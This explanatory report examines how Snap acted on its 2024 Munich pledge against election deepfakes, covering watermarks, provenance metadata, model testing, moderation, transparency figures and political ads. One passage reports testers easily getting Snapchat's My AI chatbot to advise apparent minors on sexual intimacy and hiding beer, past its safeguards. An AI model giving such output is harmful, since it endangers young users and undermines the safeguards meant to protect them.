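# What Snap did about its 2024 Munich pledge on election deepfakes

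## What did Snap promise in Munich?

Snap Inc. is the American company that makes Snapchat, a photo and video messaging app. On 16 February 2024, Snap and 19 other technology companies announced *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), a voluntary agreement also called the AI Elections Accord. They announced it at the Munich Security Conference, a yearly meeting of political leaders and security officials. More than four billion people in over 40 countries were due to vote that year. In January, robocalls using a convincing fake of President Biden's voice had already urged New Hampshire voters to skip the state's primary.

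The launch release, *Technology Industry to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), names the other 19 signatories. LinkedIn, Meta, TikTok and X run social networks. Anthropic, ElevenLabs, Inflection AI, OpenAI and Stability AI develop AI models, and Adobe, Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft are large technology companies with many products. The rest are the security firms McAfee and Trend Micro, the chip designer Arm, and two smaller companies, Nota and Truepic. The Munich Security Conference, which convenes the group, now lists 27 companies on its page for the accord, having added Gen, GitHub, Intuit, LG AI Research, NetApp, TrueMedia and ZEFR. All the additions except ZEFR had joined within three months, and were among the 26 signatories US Senator Mark Warner wrote to on 14 May 2024, according to his office's *Senate Intel Chairman Pushes Companies to Follow Through On Commitments*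 (2024).

Every signatory accepted the same text, which has no clause specific to Snap. Jennifer Stout, Snap's vice president of global public policy, said in the launch release that the accord built on the company's "longstanding commitment" to transparency and to fighting deceptive content, whether made by users or AI.

### What the accord covers

The companies targeted "Deceptive AI Election Content", which they defined as "convincing AI-generated audio, video, and images" that deceptively fake or alter how a candidate, an election official or another key figure in an election looks, sounds or acts, or that give voters false information about when, where and how they can lawfully vote. The definition excludes older tricks that need no AI, such as a misleading cut in a real video, although the signatories acknowledged that these "cheapfakes" can do the same damage.

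The accord also leaves out written text. If My AI, the chatbot built into Snapchat, typed the wrong date for an election, a voter could miss the vote, but the accord's wording would not apply because it covers only audio, video and images. The Brennan Center (2024), a law and policy institute in New York, criticised this gap and pointed out that chatbots had already helped people spread election misinformation.

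The signatories also limited the pledge to content that people create with "publicly accessible, large-scale platforms or open foundational models", or distribute on large social and publishing platforms. They excluded research demos and tools meant mainly for business customers. Those exclusions do little to exempt Snap, because it offers its AI features to ordinary users, and in *Sharing our response to Civil Society Groups on election integrity* (2024) it put the number of Snapchat users in the hundreds of millions.

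### The eight commitments

In plain words, the companies agreed to:

1. Develop and use technology that reduces the risk, including marks that let software recognise realistic AI-made media.
2. Assess their AI models to learn how people might use them to make deceptive election content.
3. Try to detect such content on their platforms where it is meant for the public and could pass for real.
4. Try to deal appropriately with what they detect, while protecting satire, art, education, documentary work and political speech.
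5. Share good practice with other companies, and explore ways to share tools and technical signals.
6. Tell the public how they handle deceptive AI election content.
7. Keep talking with civil society groups, academics and other experts.
8. Support efforts to make the public more aware of such content and harder to fool.

Commitments 1 and 2 apply to companies that make AI tools, and commitments 3 and 4 to companies that distribute other people's content. The remaining four concern a company's part in public and industry-wide efforts. Microsoft's *Meeting the moment* (2024), by the company's president Brad Smith, also distinguishes makers from distributors, though Smith counted information sharing (5) as part of detection. According to the launch release, each commitment applies only where it is relevant to a company's services. For example, Arm designs chips and has no posts to moderate.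 Snap both makes AI tools and distributes other people's content, so all eight apply to it.

In a 24 May post about the coming European elections, Snap (2024) summed up its pledge as working with others on tools to "detect and limit the spread" of AI content meant to deceive voters. That summary describes commitments 3 to 5 fairly, but it leaves out what Snap promised as a maker of AI tools.

### Which parts of Snapchat the accord reaches

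In its *Content Guidelines for Recommendation Eligibility* (2024), Snap calls Snapchat "primarily a visual messaging app". People use it mostly to send pictures and videos to friends and family. The app also has public sections, where an algorithm may recommend content to strangers. The Stories tab shows material from media companies and popular creators, Spotlight shows videos from ordinary users, and the Map shows Snaps (the app's photos and videos) of events and breaking news. Snap's *Content Recommendation Eligibility* says users can also post a story for friends only, which is separate from what they post to a public story, the Map or Spotlight.

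The app also includes Dreams and AI Snaps, AI tools that create or edit images, according to a Snap support page that Social Media Today quoted. AI Snaps come from Lenses, Snapchat's camera effects. Snap's *AI Portraits*, a guide for people who build Lenses, uses the name for Lenses that generate still images. An extend tool uses AI to make a photo look as if it was taken from further back. Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, answers questions. Snap also sells political advertising.

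Commitments 3 and 4 apply to content "intended for public distribution". They plainly cover a deepfake of a candidate on Spotlight or in a public story. The accord has no separate clause on advertising, but political ads are meant for the public, so the two commitments also cover deceptive AI images in those ads. They largely exclude fakes that one user sends to another in a private chat. This is a large exemption for an app built around private messages, and Snap could honour both commitments in full without looking at most of what its users send.

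The exemption does not cover Snap's own tools. Commitments 1 and 2 depend on which model made an image, regardless of where it is sent. If someone makes a realistic picture with Dreams and sends it to one friend, the pledge on marking still applies. This also makes practical sense, because the friend can save the picture and post it on another platform.

### Provenance and watermarks

Commitment 1 depends on provenance signals, which are marks or data attached to a file that show where it came from or how it was made. Some are for people to read and others are for software.

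A visible watermark is a mark that people can see on an image, such as the small ghost with sparkles that Snap chose for pictures made with its AI tools. Viewers need no special equipment to read it, but they have to know what it means, and anyone can crop it out.

A machine-readable marking is one that software can detect, such as metadata, which is information stored in the file alongside the picture. The main industry standard for this is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A program that follows the standard attaches a record of how someone made or edited the file, including any use of AI, and apps can show that record to users as "Content Credentials". The program also protects the record with a cryptographic hash and a signature. The hash is a short code computed from the file's contents, so it no longer matches if someone alters the picture. The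 signature lets other software check who issued the record.

A C2PA record is therefore hard to forge, but the Brennan Center called removing it "trivially easy", a matter of seconds. Without the record, the file looks like the many genuine photos that never had one. An invisible watermark, such as Google's SynthID, is a pattern in the picture itself that is too faint to notice, and its designers mean it to survive attempts at removal. Microsoft recommended using both methods together. It also suggested exploring a third, in which a company keeps a digital fingerprint of each image in a database, so that someone could trace a copy that had lost its record and watermark. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) reported that OpenAI now puts both C2PA metadata and SynthID watermarks into the media its models generate, but still warns that a determined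 person can strip them.

The accord's signatories promised to work toward attaching "machine-readable information" to realistic AI-generated content. Snap's ghost in the corner of a picture is a form of watermarking, which the accord also mentions. It helps people who see the picture but doesn't give other platforms a signal made for software to read. Commitment 3 suggests reading the identifiers that AI companies put into their output as one way to detect fakes, which works only if the companies attach them.

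### How much the wording requires

Most of the commitments contain softening language. The companies agreed only to be "working toward" marking, and only "as appropriate". They are "seeking to" detect fakes and respond to them, so a company that tries and fails has still kept its commitment. The detection work "might include" methods such as moderation services, labels that creators add themselves and ways for the public to report suspected fakes. No company promised to take fakes down. O'Brien and Swenson (2024), in *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI*, pointed this out on the day of the launch and called the accord "largely symbolic".

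The public and industry commitments require little that is new. "Continuing to engage" with experts (7) describes what a company already does, and "exploring pathways" for sharing tools (5) is something a company can do without sharing any. The firmest promises are to assess models (2) and to be transparent with the public (6), because neither is qualified by "seeking to". Assessment is something a company has either done or not done, but the text sets no standard for it and does not require anyone to publish it. For transparency, the text lists publishing a policy as one example.

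The companies also set an end date, committing to these steps "through 2024". By February 2025, Just Security's *The Munich Security Conference Provides an Opportunity to Improve* (2025) was describing the accord's one-year term as about to end. Any measure Snap introduced after December 2024 came after the pledge period, even if it was a good one.

### The first objections, and the reply

The accord has no metrics, audits or penalties. In 2024, the Brennan Center called the pledges "entirely unenforceable" and asked how anyone would tell whether they were more than "PR window-dressing". In *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), it rated the signatories based on their own reports and noted that the accord gave outsiders no way to audit them.

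On the day of the signing, Nora Benavidez of the advocacy group Free Press said in *Big Tech's Voluntary Accord* (2024) that technology companies make vague promises every election cycle and then "fail to fully deliver". Her group had counted 17 policies that Meta, Twitter and YouTube dropped between November 2022 and November 2023. That is good reason to distrust those three companies' promises, but it is not evidence about Snap. Accountable Tech (2024), another campaign group, objected to the timing because voters already needed labels on AI content and no strong provenance standard was in place to support those labels.

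The sponsors did not claim that the accord was enough. Smith wrote that it was one of many steps, that governments would have to enforce existing laws and pass new ones, and that "no one elected any tech executive" to run a country. He argued for a voluntary text because the matter was urgent and because it was valuable to get toolmakers and platforms to act together. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, defended the loose wording. He told O'Brien and Swenson that each company "quite rightly has its own set of content policies" and that the accord was not an attempt to put them all in a "straitjacket". The loose wording probably did help bring in such a mixed group, which included X, whose owner had cut its moderation teams sharply.

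The Brussels think tank Bruegel independently made a similar argument in *Tech firms' promise to fight election fakes is a good start* (2024), calling the criticisms "valid, but also beside the point". It argued that nobody had a complete solution to election deepfakes, and that even a perfect one could not have taken effect before that year's votes. Firms could still do a lot immediately, it said, and those without the staff or research to build new technology could at least share good practice and be open about what they did.

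Bruegel's point about binding rules is hard to rebut. Two years later the United States still had no comprehensive federal law on the subject, and Warner, in a letter to Snap and 16 other companies, counted the accord among "some of the only meaningful interventions" available before the 2026 midterms, according to his office's *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media* (2026). But a shortage of time does not explain why the signatories left out reporting. The Brennan Center had asked each company to report monthly on matters such as the results of its risk assessments, the amount of AI content it removed and the number of people working on the problem. A company could have supplied this without a new law or new technology, but the accord did not require Snap to publish any of it.

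## What did Snap do about its own AI tools?

Snap's main public step on its own AI tools was a watermark. On 16 April 2024, two months after the Munich announcement, Snap (2024) said it would "soon" put a small ghost logo with sparkles on images made with its generative AI features. In the same post, it described the labels it already used in the app and the tests it had run on its image models.

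### The ghost and the in-app labels

The ghost appears when a user exports an AI image from Snapchat or saves it to the phone's camera roll. Inside the app, Snap uses other labels. A friend who receives an image from Dreams sees a "context card" with more information. The extend tool has a sparkle icon, but Snap described it as a notice for the person making the Snap and did not mention one for the recipient.

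It isn't entirely clear which tools add the ghost. Snap gave only Dreams and AI Snaps as examples on the support page that Social Media Today quoted. PetaPixel's *Snapchat to Watermark AI-Generated Images* reported that photos people alter with AI would get the mark too, but Beebom, another technology site, could not tell whether Snap would apply it to the extend tool. Edited photos matter in elections because a real photo of a candidate with one false detail can be more convincing than a completely invented scene.

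Snap wrote in its April post that the watermark "will appear", but on its support page it wrote only that one "may be added". The weaker wording allows for unmarked images, and nobody appears to have published a count of how often the images carry the watermark.

On the support page, Snap explained that the ghost means an image "is not real or based on real events", even if it looks realistic. But the symbol has no words, and Snapchat's own logo is a ghost, so someone who sees the image on another site could easily think the mark means it was sent with Snapchat and not realize that AI made it.

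Removing the watermark breaks Snap's terms, according to Social Media Today. That gives Snap grounds to act against an account, but only if it learns of the removal. Someone who crops the watermark out of a copy they found on another site may not have a Snapchat account.

Snap gave no launch date for the watermark in April. It was already using the watermark when it answered Senator Warner's questions about the accord on 24 May, according to the Brennan Center's summary of the reply. Snap probably introduced it during the roughly five weeks in between, before the European elections in June and the American one in November.

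### What Snap told the Senate

Senator Mark Warner's office, in *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies on Efforts to Crack Down* (2024), published Snap's reply on 7 August alongside those of 19 other companies. The Brennan Center's summary of it has three points about provenance:

- Snap put its watermark on the surface of the image and not in the metadata.
- It had a "content ID" for images from its own tools, which worked only while they stayed on Snapchat.
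- It was considering software that reads C2PA metadata, but had not introduced it.

The content ID may count as the machine-readable marking in commitment 1 within Snapchat, but other platforms cannot use it. Reading C2PA data would help Snap recognise other companies' AI images, but it would not mark images made with Snap's own tools, and the summary records no plan to attach C2PA data to those.

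Some other signatories were further along in 2024. TikTok is probably the closest comparison, since it also runs a social app with built-in AI effects. In its reply to Warner, it said it would start attaching C2PA metadata to AI content made on TikTok in the coming months, and it later reported that it had begun, according to the Brennan Center. Amazon had already added invisible watermarks to the output of its Titan image generator.

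Snap's ghost has the advantage of staying in the picture if someone takes a screenshot of a saved copy, whereas a screenshot normally loses the original file's metadata. PetaPixel also thought the ghost was easier to recognise than the hidden marks that Google and OpenAI had announced. But a company can use visible and hidden marks together, so these advantages do not explain why Snap did not add a hidden one.

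### An illustration: one picture leaves the app

In this invented example, someone uses one of Snapchat's AI tools to make a realistic picture of a candidate accepting a bribe, and sends it to a friend. The friend saves it, crops it and posts it on another platform. The table shows how Snap's 2024 descriptions of its labels apply to each step.

| Step | What people can see | What software can read |
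|---|---|---|
| The user makes the picture | Labels in the app showing that the tool uses AI | Snap's content ID |
| The user sends it to a friend on Snapchat | A context card, if the picture came from Dreams | Snap's content ID |
| The friend saves it to the camera roll | The ghost, if Snap adds one | Nothing from Snap |
| The friend crops out the ghost | Nothing | Nothing |
| The friend posts it on another platform | Nothing, unless the friend or the platform adds a label | Nothing |

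The picture loses its machine-readable signal at the third step, before anyone has tried to hide anything, because the content ID stops working outside Snapchat and Snap has put nothing in the metadata to replace it. After that, the ghost is the only signal, and the friend can crop it out in a few seconds. Cropping might not be necessary, since Snap said it adds the ghost when a picture is exported or saved, so a screenshot taken inside the app might never have one.

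The platform where the picture ends up can still try to recognise it with detection software or ask the friend to declare it, but neither method is dependable. Meta warns on a help page about its AI labels that "not all AI content contains the information needed to identify it", and this picture would be an example.

The case assumes that Snap's tools would make the picture. In its April 2024 letter to civil society groups, Snap wrote that it had restricted its text-to-image features from generating "the likeness of known political figures". If that filter works, it protects voters better than any watermark, because it stops the tools from making the fake. It would presumably work best for national leaders. Snap did not explain who counts as "known", and a candidate for a town council might well not count.

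### Marking in 2025 and 2026

Snap has since released more powerful tools. PPC Land, an advertising trade publication, dates three of them. Snap made its Imagine Lens free to users in the United States in October 2025. In December it launched Animate It, which makes videos from any prompt a user types, and in March 2026 it added AI Clips to its software for Lens developers. The 2024 watermark announcement covered only images, so it left open whether Snap would mark AI-generated videos.

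Snap has described only in general terms how it marks the output of its own AI tools. *Election Integrity*, Snap's current page on elections, cites "watermarks on downloaded content" as an example for its text-to-image features and does not mention video. *Rewarding Authentic Creativity on Spotlight* (2026), a 31 July post about which videos Snap recommends, says that content people edit with Snap's AI tools will "include transparency indicators". PPC Land pointed out that the post names no watermarking standard or provenance protocol. The indicators could be hidden signals or labels that viewers see in the app.

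Snap does not appear to have announced that it has joined C2PA or that it attaches Content Credentials to its own output. *Why AI literacy is the new safety imperative*, published on 17 August 2026 by Snap's head of platform safety, Jacqueline Beauchere, lists the company's work on deepfakes without mentioning metadata. This is weak evidence that Snap has done neither, because much of the post is about sexual images. The post does show that Snap already works with machine-readable signals from outside the company. Through two programmes against the sharing of intimate images, it receives digital fingerprints of known pictures and uses them to find copies.

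By comparison, OpenAI uses both C2PA metadata and SynthID watermarks. According to OpenAI, the metadata can hold more detail, while the watermark may survive a screenshot or some edits. Anyone can upload an image to a public OpenAI page to check it for either signal. If the invented picture of the candidate had come from ChatGPT, the watermark might have survived the crop, and a journalist could have checked for it. Finding neither signal would not rule out ChatGPT, because an image can lose both.

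Hidden signals also work only if the platforms that receive them can read them. A March 2026 study by the publication Indicator, as described by the news industry standards body IPTC, found that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled all the images and videos from OpenAI's models. But some images from Meta AI, which marks its output with a different kind of metadata, were labelled on Instagram and not on LinkedIn, TikTok or YouTube. A machine-readable mark from Snap would therefore have helped only on some platforms. Fewer platforms read such marks in 2024, so the omission mattered less then than it does now.

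Pressure to use both kinds of mark has grown. In 2026 Senator Mark Warner's office published a letter urging makers of AI models and editing software to attach content credentials and other signals, "including metadata and prominent visible watermarks", to anything people create with their products. The European Union AI Act's duties on marking and disclosing AI content began to apply on 2 August 2026. PPC Land reported that companies risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover for breaking them. Snap did not mention the law in its July post.

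### How Snap tested its image tools

Snap's most specific evidence on commitment 2, the promise to assess its models, is a red-teaming exercise, in which testers try to make a system produce things it should refuse. In the April 2024 post, Snap reported "more than 2,500 hours of work" on its image models with HackerOne, a company that recruits outside security researchers to look for flaws.

That is somewhat more than one person's working year, and using outsiders is better than relying only on the team that built the safeguards. But Snap published no results. It did not say how often the testers got past its safeguards, what it fixed afterwards, or whether anyone tried to make a deepfake of a candidate or a false voting notice. It also did not say when the work was done, and some or all of it may have come before the Munich pledge.

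Snap also said it reviews the prompts its own team writes for image-generating AI Lenses, checking for problematic wording before a Lens goes live. This works for a Lens with a fixed style, where Snap writes the prompt and the user only supplies a face. It is much less useful for a tool like Animate It, because users write their own prompts and Snap has to catch bad requests as they arrive.

Snap's reply to Warner added a little. The Brennan Center's summary mentions adversarial testing of Snap's content policies for AI, which is much the same as red-teaming. Most of what the summary lists under assessment is moderation of posts, such as stricter checks on content that Snap's algorithms recommend. Moderation can stop a fake from spreading on Snapchat, but it doesn't measure how easily Snap's own models will produce one.

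Anthropic gave a fuller account in the same document. It tested its models for specific election risks, including how well they resisted requests for disinformation, then published its method and some numerical results in June 2024. Snap may have done comparable work privately, but without published results, outsiders cannot tell whether its testing covered elections.

The filter on political figures is equally hard to check. In its 2024 letter, Snap promised a restriction on their likenesses and said more broadly that it limits its AI products' ability to generate material that could "deceive voters". As of 2026, Snap's page on its election safeguards includes neither statement, although much of the surrounding text is the same. The first was the company's clearest statement that its image tools won't depict politicians. Snap may have shortened the page and kept the filters.

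### My AI and questions about voting

Although the accord leaves out written text, Snap presented My AI's rules as part of its election work. In the April 2024 letter, Snap wrote that My AI may give information about political events and background on social issues. Snap had programmed it not to offer opinions on candidates or encourage people to vote for a particular outcome. Snap repeats those rules almost word for word on its current page.

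Both rules are about political bias. Neither covers practical questions, such as when registration closes or where the polling place is, even though a wrong answer could keep someone from voting. Snap has not explained on either page whether My AI answers such questions, sends people to an official source or declines. Snap did say it wants users to know where and how to vote, but the methods it listed were media partnerships and outside voter-registration services. By comparison, Anthropic told Warner that it used software to spot election questions and redirect users to official information, according to the Brennan Center.

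Snap bans misinformation about voting dates and eligibility, and says its policies cover AI-generated content as well as users' posts. On a plain reading, a wrong election date from My AI would break Snap's rules. The ban lets Snap act after a mistake but does not make the chatbot's answers more accurate, and Snap has published no accuracy tests for voting questions. The Brennan Center also noted that Snap did not mention its chatbot when it told Warner how it assessed its models.

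Fortune (2024) reported in February that election officials and AI researchers had tested several chatbots and found that systems such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini tended to send voters to nonexistent polling places or give answers based on outdated information. Seth Bluestein, a Republican city commissioner in Philadelphia who took part, said the chatbots were "not ready for primetime" on election information.

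No published test of chatbots on election questions appears to have included My AI. Snap built it on OpenAI's GPT technology, so GPT-4's mistakes in 2024 are a reason to suspect similar ones in My AI. But Snap gives the chatbot its own instructions, which could make its answers to voters better or worse than GPT-4's.

Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews technology for families, tested My AI on other subjects. In earlier tests, the chatbot had given testers posing as underage users advice on sexual intimacy and on where to hide beer. The group's reviewers later got similar answers with little effort, and found replies that reinforced stereotypes without triggering Snap's safeguards. These results don't show how My AI handles questions about voting, but they are a good reason not to take Snap's description of the chatbot's programming as proof of how it behaves.

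The gap remained in 2026. Before that year's midterms, States United's *AI and Elections* tested ChatGPT and Google AI, but not My AI, on registration, voting locations, election dates, mail voting and candidates. The answers had become more accurate but were still incomplete and inconsistent. States United chose those two tools because they are among the most widely used, which is sensible for a study of voters in general. But My AI reaches a younger audience, and Snap says it has "significant reach with new and first-time voters", the people most likely to need help with the basics of voting.

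## What did Snap do about deceptive posts and political ads?

Most of the AI fakes that could reach Snapchat users would come from other companies' tools, which Snap's ghost watermark does not cover. Snap dealt with these fakes mainly through rules it already had. Snap's *Planning for the 2024 Elections* (2024) came out on 23 January, more than three weeks before the Munich announcement. It already described a ban on deepfakes, human review of every political ad and a check of those ads for misleading uses of AI. Much of what Snap later presented as its work on commitments 3 and 4 was therefore existing practice, which the accord allowed.

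### The rules for posts

Snap bans "purposefully misleading content, like deepfakes", whether a person or an AI system made it, a kind of ban that Accountable Tech found at only one other platform it compared, TikTok. Snap explained its election rules more fully in its April 2024 letter to civil society groups, which answered an appeal from more than 200 organisations, researchers and journalists. In the letter, Snap listed four kinds of banned election content:

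- **Procedural interference:** false information about how to vote, such as a wrong date or eligibility rule.
- **Participation interference:** threats or rumours that could keep people from voting.
- **Fraudulent participation:** encouragement to vote illegally or destroy ballots.
- **Delegitimisation:** false or misleading claims, for example about results, that aim to discredit democratic institutions.

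These categories cover false voting information well, but they are a poorer fit for the other half of the accord's definition, fakes of candidates and officials. A fake video of a candidate insulting voters doesn't misstate election procedure or threaten anyone, so a moderator would have to remove it under the general ban on deepfakes or the rules on impersonation. Snap seems to have expected such cases, since it gives its moderators internal guidance on how election risks overlap with impersonation and harassment.

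The rules apply to all users "irrespective of their prominence". On paper, a candidate who posts a deepfake of an opponent gets no exemption.

### How Snap finds and removes false posts

Snap relies heavily on the design of the app to limit deceptive posts. Snapchat has no live streaming, and Snap broadly limits the spread of political information unless it comes from publishers and creators it trusts, such as *The Wall Street Journal* and *Le Monde*. Snap also moderates public content before its algorithms can show it to a large audience. According to the Brennan Center's summary of Snap's reply to Senator Warner, a person reviews any content that is reaching a large audience, although the summary doesn't give the number of views that triggers a review. If an unknown account posted a deepfake of a candidate to Spotlight, the post should face one check before many strangers saw it and another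 if it became popular.

Users can report posts in the app, and approved organisations and government authorities can send Snap urgent concerns through its trusted flagger programme. Snap promises these flaggers a response within 48 hours, according to notes of a March 2026 meeting published by Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European child safety initiative. Snap said that the limit is for complex cases and that the median response time is much shorter. The meeting was about child safety, so response times for election cases may differ. But a good deepfake would be a complex case, so a response could take up to two days, which is a long time in the last week of a campaign.

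Snap removes any post it decides is deceptive and harmful. "We don't label it, we don't downrank it; we take it down", Snap wrote to the civil society groups. The user gets a strike and a warning, may lose account privileges after further violations, and can appeal.

This is stricter than the accord, which also allowed Snap to leave a fake up with a label giving context. Removal is the better response to a wrong voting date, because a label leaves the wrong date on the screen. It works less well when moderators are unsure about a video. If Snap rules out both labels and reduced distribution, they can only leave the video up without a warning or remove it, and they could mistakenly remove satire, which the signatories promised to protect. Removal also doesn't correct the impression of people who have already watched the video.

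According to the Brennan Center, TikTok told Warner that it both removed misleading AI content about public figures and automatically labelled other uploads when their C2PA metadata showed that AI had made them.

### Judging posts without checking for AI

Snap told Warner in May 2024 that it did not try to detect whether AI had made a post. According to the Brennan Center's summary, Snap enforced its rules on all content in the same way and assessed that content for election risk. Snap was also not yet reading C2PA metadata, which some other companies use to mark their output.

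There is a good case for this approach. A misleadingly cut video can deceive a voter just as much as a deepfake can, and a rule about harm covers both. Detection software was also unreliable. Adobe, another signatory, told Warner that it did not think the available tools were accurate enough. On Snapchat, a detector would flag many harmless pictures because the app encourages people to alter their photos with AI.

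The weakness shows when the only false thing about a video is that the event in it never happened. For example, someone might post a realistic fake of a candidate promising to close a local hospital. A moderator can look up an election date, but no official source lists everything a candidate has said. If the promise sounds plausible, the moderator may mistake the video for an ordinary campaign clip and leave it up. A C2PA record naming an AI tool would give the moderator a reason to check more closely. The record might be missing, but when it is there, reading it is far easier than guessing from the picture.

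So Snap's approach should work better against false voting information than against fakes of people, which were the main worry behind the accord. The approach still fits the loose wording of commitment 3, because Snap used two of the methods the accord suggests, moderation and user reports. A company could use only those two methods and never find out which posts on its platform were AI-made.

### What the removal figures cover

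Snap has published figures on false information since before the accord, but its figures for 2024 and later don't separate AI-made election content from other false information. In its January 2024 plan, Snap reported removing just over 1,000 pieces of false information worldwide during the 2022 US midterm cycle, typically in under an hour.

The later figures come from three of Snap's half-yearly reports: *Transparency Report* (2025) for the second half of 2024, which includes the US presidential election; *Transparency Report* (2025) for the first half of 2025; and *Transparency Report* (2026) for the second half of 2025. In these reports, an "enforcement" is an action against a piece of content or an account.

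| Period | Enforcements for false information | User reports of false information | Enforcements after automated detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 6,539 | 536,886 | 85 |
| January to June 2025 | 2,088 | 606,979 | 61 |
| July to December 2025 | 5,233 | 795,267 | 31 |

The 61 is the total minus the enforcements that followed user reports. These figures are all worldwide. Snap's *United States* pages list 2,376 enforcements for false information in the second half of 2024 and 753 in the second half of 2025. The drop suggests that the U.S. election accounted for many of the 2024 cases. Snap attributed a 26 percent rise in reports of false information in late 2024 mainly to political events, including that election.

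Nearly all the enforcements began with a user's report. Automated tools led to just 85 of the 6,539 in late 2024, or 1.3 percent. Snap thus depended heavily on users noticing false content, and users are unlikely to report a fake that has fooled them. TikTok told the Brennan Center that in the third quarter of 2024 it found over 97 percent of the videos it removed under its integrity and authenticity rules before anyone reported them. The two companies' categories differ, so the gap doesn't fairly measure their relative skill.

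Most reports of false information led to no action. Snap took about 12 enforcement actions per 1,000 reports in late 2024 and fewer than 7 per 1,000 in late 2025. Many people probably report claims they merely dislike, but Snap may also have missed real violations. Outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed to the low rate.

When Snap acted on false information in late 2024, the median time from detection to final action was one minute. That time is measured from when Snap receives a report or its tools find the post, which could be days after the upload. One minute is too short to investigate whether a video is genuine, so the typical case must have been obvious or a copy of something Snap had already judged.

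In the April 2024 letter, Snap also cited the share of its enforcement that involved harmful false information as evidence that its design works. This was 0.0038 percent of the content it acted against in the first half of 2023. Because the figure is a share of enforcement, not of all posts, a platform that missed every fake would score zero. The equivalent share was about 0.065 percent in the second half of 2024, about 17 times higher, but in between Snap had added new ways to report content and begun to publish more of its automated detections. Snap had also corrected the label "content enforced" because, as its *Transparency Report* (2024) explains, earlier counts had included actions against accounts. For the same reasons, the 1,000 pieces from 2022 are a poor baseline for the table.

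Snap has since published a more useful measure, the share of views that go to content it found to break its rules. For false information, this was 0.00002 percent in the first half of 2025, or one view in five million, and it rounded to zero in the second half. There is no such figure for false information during the 2024 election, and the measure excludes any fakes that Snap never recognised.

None of these numbers shows how many deepfakes of candidates Snap removed. A moderator might have recorded a deepfake as false information or as impersonation, a category in which Snap reported another 8,798 enforcements in late 2024. In a filing to California on the third quarter of 2023, Snap wrote that it could not separate violations in text, images and video because of the way it tracked the data. Snap also chose not to detect AI content, which makes AI fakes even harder to count. TikTok told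 the Brennan Center that it did publish data on its removals of AI content during the 2024 US election, so it was possible for a social media company to do this.

### How a political ad reaches the screen

Snap controls political ads more tightly than posts because it can hold every ad until someone approves it. Snap earned over $16 million from political ads in the first ten months of 2024, according to *Social media platforms fall short on enforcing ads policies* (Read and Mahoney, 2024).

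In an April 2024 post about the US elections, Snap (2024) described a registration and certification process for vetting ad buyers, which starts with a form. Snap's advertising policy bars anyone outside the country where a political ad will run from paying for it. The policy counts as political any ads about candidates and ballot measures, appeals to vote or register, and ads on disputed issues such as abortion and immigration. This broad definition matters because a platform's public database holds only the ads that the platform classes as political, as Kurek, Harper and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Rules of the Road*. Google's definition, by contrast, was limited to elections.

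A person then reviews the ad, which includes what Snap called "a thorough check for any misleading use of AI". Snap did not explain in the letter how reviewers do this. They may rely mostly on looking at the ad and on what the advertiser tells them, since Snap told Warner at about the same time that it neither detected AI content nor read C2PA data. Ad reviewers have one advantage over moderators of posts, because they can question a known advertiser. Snap reserves the right to demand evidence for an advertiser's factual claims.

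Snap wrote in the letter that it fact-checked every political ad before running it, and that it worked "as needed" with the Poynter Institute, an American journalism organisation, and other members of the International Fact-Checking Network. This suggests that Snap's own staff checked the routine ads and sent only some to outside experts. The post for American users, published the next day, left out "as needed" and could give readers the impression that Poynter checked every ad.

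Once approved, a political ad must carry a "paid for by" message naming the person or organisation behind it. In the United States, an election ad must also state whether a candidate or organisation authorised it. The ad then goes into the Snap Political Ads Library, a public archive that begins in 2018. Snap says the library includes targeting and costs, but does not mention any record of whether an ad used AI. Snap also bars influencers from promoting paid political content outside the normal ad formats, which would otherwise be an easy way to avoid the review.

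### Does Snap ban AI in political ads?

Snap bans deceptive uses of AI in political ads, but its political advertising policy does not ban synthetic media outright. A copy of the policy from November 2026 does not mention AI. Snap prohibits content that is "misleading, deceptive, impersonates any person or entity". A deepfake of an opponent would normally break that rule, but a cartoon made with an image generator would not.

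Snap's rule is reasonable, because a ban on all AI content would catch harmless uses such as translation or a generated background. A harder case is an AI-made scene of a ruined city with a warning about what an opponent would do in office. It makes no specific false claim, yet some viewers could take it for news footage, so a label would help. Kurek and colleagues found in September 2024 that every platform they studied banned false or misleading synthetic media in political ads. They named Google, Meta and Reddit, but not Snap, as platforms that had also introduced a requirement to disclose AI content. Meta (2026) still requires advertisers to disclose AI in certain political ads, and in June 2026 it said it was adding information to ads it detects were made with other companies' AI tools.

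Free Press has asked all social media platforms for human review of political ads, labels on those that use generative AI, and a ban on deepfakes in them. Snap's stated policies include human review and most of the deepfake ban, but its political ad rules don't require the AI labels.

There is little evidence of how well the review works. Read and Mahoney, of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, found no ads that broke Snap's rules in a sample from April to September 2024. Snap's figures show that its general ad review misses some ads that break its rules. In the second half of 2024, users reported 43,098 published ads of all kinds, and Snap removed 17,833. In the second half of 2025, it removed 47,266 of the 81,976 reported. Snap does not report political ads separately, or distinguish deceptive ads from those it removed for adult content or copyright. Political ads get extra checks, so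 their failure rate may be much lower, but the published data don't show whether it is.

### What has changed since 2024

Snap's current election page repeats much of the April 2024 letter, with small changes. In 2024, Snap wrote that "every political ad" was human-reviewed and fact-checked. It now writes that "political ads" are, which most readers would take to mean the same thing. Snap no longer names Poynter, referring only to members of the fact-checking network. It also no longer mentions the Munich accord, as might be expected now that the pledge period has ended.

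Snap's wording on deceptive posts has changed from "we remove it" to "we remove it when we find it". Snap had already made this qualification in January 2024, when it promised to remove such content if it found it or someone reported it. The newer wording is more accurate, since Snap can't remove posts it hasn't noticed. Snap makes a weaker commitment in a new passage on moderation, where it says it "may take proportionate measures", including removal, but on the same page it still promises to take deceptive content down "in all cases".

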